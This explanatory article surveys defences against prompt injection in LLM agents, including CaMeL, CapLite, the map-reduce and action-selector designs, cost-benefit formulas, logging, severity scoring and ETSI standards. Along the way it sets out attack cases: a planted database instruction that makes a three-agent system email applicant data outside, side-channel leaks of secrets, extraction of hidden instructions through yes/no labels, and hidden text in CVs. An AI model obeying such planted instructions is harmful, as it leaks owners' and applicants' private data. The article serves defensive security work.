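CaMeL stopped all but 20 attacks, and 17 of those succeeded against a single small model. But agents with CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as agents without a defence. Many of the models couldn't write a working program. Granite-4.2-8B failed 68% of the time, even though CaMeL lets a model try to repair its program up to ten times. In the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, so CaMeL probably reduces usefulness less with the large commercial models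 it was designed for.

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces, such as a list of permitted actions. When the model writes a lax rule, attacks get through. Xu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families. In both, the larger models followed planted instructions more often, and the rules they wrote for Progent and IPIGuard let more attacks through. This is evidence against waiting for better models to solve the problem. However, the models compared were mostly small, and the best commercial models have resisted attacks much better than their weaker rivals.

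CapLite, by Xu and colleagues, uses fixed rules to derive permissions from the tool descriptions. Its model has to commit to its actions before it reads anything, and it can send or change something only if the owner's request states the recipient, amount or object. If the owner describes a colleague without naming her, the agent has to ask the owner to confirm. CapLite doesn't protect the wording of messages or of the agent's answer to the owner. The perfect score also depends on leaving out cases in which the attacker only wanted to insert a sentence into that answer.

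CaMeL also increases token use with large models. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, and the fees for commercial models came to $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. Extra checks against faked screen elements raised the total to as much as $18.37. Even the higher price is small for a task that saves somebody ten minutes, so lost usefulness will usually matter more than the fees.

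### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They asked the system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, but an instruction planted in the database made it also email the details to an outside address.

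All three agents followed their own rules. The coordinating agent stored the summary as untrusted data, but then put it into the text of its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as its user's, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent and never with the separate channels. Reporting only the 0.2% would have made the unfixed system look safe, although an attacker could deliberately exploit its flaw.

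Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in the way CaMeL tracks secrets. In a simplified version of their example, a program starts with a public note that says "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the note unchanged, so CaMeL still treats it as public, although anyone who reads it learns something about the balance. In another leak, an attacker learns one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocked an attempt, and repeats this to learn the rest.

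A stranger might have trouble exploiting this, because the privileged model that writes the program doesn't read their text. The finding about usefulness is more worrying. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL with such policies, which may explain part of the loss they measured. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without them. A usefulness figure for CaMeL means little unless readers know which policies were on.

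Garby and colleagues built an agent on a programming language whose protections they proved correct with a proof-checking program. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how the language tracks information, so if an owner writes a bad policy, the language will still enforce it.

### Two simpler designs

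*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes six designs. CaMeL is an example of the most elaborate, in which the agent writes programs. Many applications don't need that, and two of the other designs are simple enough for a small company to build.

In the action-selector design, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to his last order, or to the page for changing his password or payment details. The results of these actions never go back to the model, so text in an order or a product review can't influence it. But the chatbot can't do anything its developers didn't think of, and it can't read a result and decide what to do next.

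The map-reduce design suits systems that have to read many documents from strangers. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked "yes", and another model, which sees none of the rejected files, writes the email. An attacker can still write a file that is wrongly marked as an invoice, but they could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

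If the model that writes the email in the last step also reads the contents of the accepted files, a planted instruction could take effect again. That model should receive only the yes-or-no answers, and the software should attach the files. The design also fails for tasks that require comparing documents, such as finding two invoices for the same work.

How much a fixed plan limits an agent depends on how often its work requires it to act on what it reads. *Design Patterns* says that an email assistant should very rarely need to choose its actions on the basis of untrusted text, so a fixed plan would restrict it very little. But a survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that 34 of 41 published defences couldn't handle tasks where the owner tells the agent to follow instructions from somewhere else, such as a list of jobs in a colleague's email. Both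 can be right, because owners ask for different things. Someone who uses an agent to look things up will hardly notice the limits, but someone who wants it to work through his inbox will run into them every day.

### When each approach makes sense

Limits are worth their cost if they prevent more harm than the value of the work they prevent:

$$n\,(p_1 - p_2)\,L > C$$

Here *n* is the number of attacks in a year, $p_1$ is their success rate without the limits, $p_2$ is their success rate with the limits, *L* is the harm from one successful attack, and *C* is the value of the tasks that the limits keep the agent from completing.

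Limits on what an agent can do are worth more when a successful attack would do more harm. Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 hostile emails a year, 0.5% of them succeed, and limits would stop all five. Suppose the limits also block 3,000 tasks a year worth $2 each, at a cost of $6,000. If the agent can only write summaries and a false one does $200 of harm, the limits prevent $1,000 of harm and aren't worth having. If it can send out takeover plans and a leak costs $1 million, they prevent $5 million of harm and are worth having. Apart from the 0.5%, these numbers are invented, but no plausible change to them would reverse the second result.

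The success rate of attacks depends on the stakes. An attacker who expects to earn a million dollars will study the defence and try many wordings, so tests with beginners underestimate how often such an attacker will succeed. This weakens the case for relying on training and filters where an attack would do the most harm. They are a reasonable main defence for a system whose mistakes are minor, visible and easy to undo, such as one that drafts text for a person to check. A system that can make payments, delete data, or both read private data and send it out needs limits that hold even when the model obeys the attacker.

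Asking the owner to confirm important actions is a compromise between securing the model and limiting what it can do. It works if requests are rare and the owner can see what he is approving. *Design Patterns* warns that tired people approve unsafe actions, that most users can't judge a technical command, and that even a careful user may miss data hidden in characters the screen doesn't display.

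### Listing what goes in and what comes out

A threat model for a classifier can be short because a classifier has few inputs and outputs. For an agent, the designer has to list every source of text, every tool and every place the output goes.

| Question | Spam filter | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text reaches the model? | Senders; whoever supplied or labelled the training messages | All of these, plus the writers of attachments, calendar invitations, web pages, file names and other agents' replies |
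| What can the model set in motion? | Moving a message to a folder | Anything its tools allow, including several tools in combination |
| Where does the output go? | To the mail program | To the owner's screen, outside recipients, other software and the agent's own notes for later |

The designer should list each source with the least trusted person who can put text there. Even a company's own calendar is an external source if strangers can send invitations that appear in it. The list should also include the agent's own notes, because an instruction that gets into them can affect the agent weeks later.

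Tools need to be checked in combination because ones that are harmless separately can do harm together. *Design Patterns* gives the example of an assistant that is allowed only to find and move files. A planted instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

Outputs are the easiest part to overlook. nccdavid describes a model that labels jokes as funny or unfunny. The user sees only the label, but can try to make that label answer a yes-or-no question about the model's hidden instructions. Each answer can halve the possibilities, so identifying one of 26 letters takes at most five questions, and 200 letters would take about 1,000. If the software reports an error whenever the model returns anything but the two labels, the error also reveals information. Other programs may also misread the output. If a model writes a comma-separated table, one extra comma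 can move a number into the wrong column.

### Testing and logging

A fixed set of old attacks can make any system look safe, as the older cases in *The Devil is in the Context* did for an agent with no defence. Testers should therefore include adaptive attacks and report how many attempts the attackers had.

A system that limits what the model can do also needs a different test. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already been fooled, and checks whether the surrounding software blocks it. This takes less skill than inventing attacks, and the result stays valid when the developer replaces the model. The limits in that study lowered usefulness by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving the actions that needed approval.

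David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because attackers usually have to refine their attacks, and their early attempts may show up as errors. An agent trying to use a tool it has no permission for is a better warning sign than any phrase in an email. The log will contain private mail, so it needs at least as much protection as the mailbox.

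### Old practices that hold and old practices that fail

| Practice | Classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the source of training data | Necessary | Necessary, and the text it reads in use needs the same check |
| Retraining on recent attacks | Helps until attackers adapt | Makes common attacks rarer, with no guarantee against new wordings |
| Limiting queries and hiding confidence scores | Slows attackers who need feedback | Slows a hostile user, but not a stranger who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies |
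| Blocking forbidden words or phrases | Of some use when the attacker needs those words | Fails, because he can reword the instruction |
| Giving the software few permissions | Good practice, but there is little to take away | The main protection when the model is fooled |

David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases. A spammer selling a particular drug has to name it, which gives a filter something to look for, but an instruction to forward an email needs no unusual words. A phrase list may still catch attackers who copy a template from the web, as most do, but it shouldn't be an operator's reason for thinking it is safe to connect a tool.

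### Severity scores that hardly differ

Security teams use severity scores to help decide what to fix first. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, examined whether these scores can rank attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction. They scored each attack with four common systems: CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC.

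Each system asks about several factors, such as how difficult the attack is or whether the attacker needs an account. For factors with numerical ratings, Mansour Bahar and Wazan divided the standard deviation by the mean to see how much the ratings varied. For factors with named values, they used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of attacks with value *k*. If half of the attacks have one value and half another, the entropy is 1 bit. If 54 of the 56 have the same value and two have another, it is 0.22 bits, and the factor hardly helps to tell the attacks apart.

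The scores varied very little across the 56 attacks. Factors with a fixed set of values, like those in CVSS, did worst, and more general ones did somewhat better. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that language models need their own scoring systems.

Some of this sameness may come from the method. Three language models produced the scores, and the researchers averaged and rounded them before review. Averaging and rounding tend to remove differences. The researchers checked the method on nine known software flaws and got scores close to the official ones. But all nine flaws date from 2019 or earlier, so the official scores may have been in the models' training data.

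The severity of a prompt injection depends on what the model is connected to, which a description of the attack technique doesn't include. Even for EchoLeak, where the product was known, Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave different severity scores. An operator will learn more by scoring the worst action each source of text could trigger in their own system than by scoring the technique.

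### What the standards ask for

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies the same requirements to predictive and generative systems. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published it as a technical specification in April 2025. According to ETSI (2025), it contains 13 principles and 72 trackable provisions, covering a system's life from design to disposal. A revised version with the same title (ETSI, 2025) became a European standard that December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

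Although the provisions are the same for every system, they demand very different amounts of work. Here is how some of them would apply to two mail systems:

| Provision | Spam filter | Mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system only the permissions it needs | Permission to move messages | A separate decision for each tool and each mailbox |
| Manage the risk from functions nobody needs | Little to remove | Switch off image input, for example, if the agent only needs text |
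| Document where public training data came from | Often a modest collection of emails | Much of the web, usually in the hands of another company |
| Log what the system and its users do | Labels and corrections | Tool calls, and enough of the prompt to explain them |
| Test again after a major update | Measure accuracy and known evasions | Repeat the attacks on the whole system |

The last provision is a recommendation ("should"), and the others are at least partly requirements ("shall"). ETSI also states that some heightened risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies.

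The standard gives little specific guidance on prompt injection. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the differences between AI and other software, but none of the provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples, all of which predate large language models. A company could follow that provision fully without considering what an email from a stranger could make its agent do. The standard also recommends independent testers but does not require testing with attacks that adapt to the defence.

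Other bodies emphasise different things. David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists attacks on predictive and generative systems separately, but it sets no requirements for companies. ETSI still cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy. An organisation that runs both kinds of system could use the ETSI provisions as its checklist and take the attacks to consider under each provision from the newer lists.

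### The CV screener, built a third time

The employer who screens CVs can apply these rules without giving up the language model. The version that was easy to attack put the job description and the CV in one prompt and let the model decide who got an interview. *Design Patterns* proposes a map-reduce design for such a system.

The employer writes the criteria before any CV arrives. For each applicant, the software starts a fresh copy of the model with no tools and no access to other CVs. The model reports whether the CV shows experience of Python, SQL, statistics and machine learning, and the software accepts only a yes or no for each. Ordinary code then applies the formula from the original keyword version, giving each "yes" the same weight as the matching keyword. The years of experience still come from a form that the employer checks.

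The model can now return only 16 (2⁴) different replies about an applicant, so it can't write him a reference, reveal another applicant's details or disparage his rivals.

The employer also regains a guaranteed limit on scores, which the prompted version had lost. Even if the model obeys every hidden sentence, no score can exceed 6 points plus half a point for each year of experience. The new version is still better than counting keywords, because the model can recognise that someone who "built regression models in R" knows statistics.

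An applicant with enough experience can still cheat. One hidden sentence that turns four answers into "yes" has the same effect as four hidden keywords had in the first version. The redesign has turned prompt injection back into evasion, with a known maximum effect. The employer can make this harder by having the software read an image of each page, so that white text on a white background disappears, and by having the model quote the passage behind every "yes" for a recruiter to check. Neither step helps against a plausible lie in visible text, a problem that predates CV-reading software.

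The system becomes less useful to recruiters, who can no longer ask it an open question, such as which of two candidates seems more original. *Design Patterns* suggests that a privileged model could write a template for a comparison, with gaps that separate models fill in from each CV, but an applicant can still get false claims about himself into the comparison. A recruiter who finds the system too restrictive may paste the CVs into an ordinary chatbot, which brings back all the risks of the old design.

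Other applicants remain exposed too. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, an applicant who gets four false answers from the model takes a place from an honest one, even though *Design Patterns* points out that a hostile CV can't lower anyone else's score. The employer may discover the lie at the interview, but by then he has already rejected the honest applicant.
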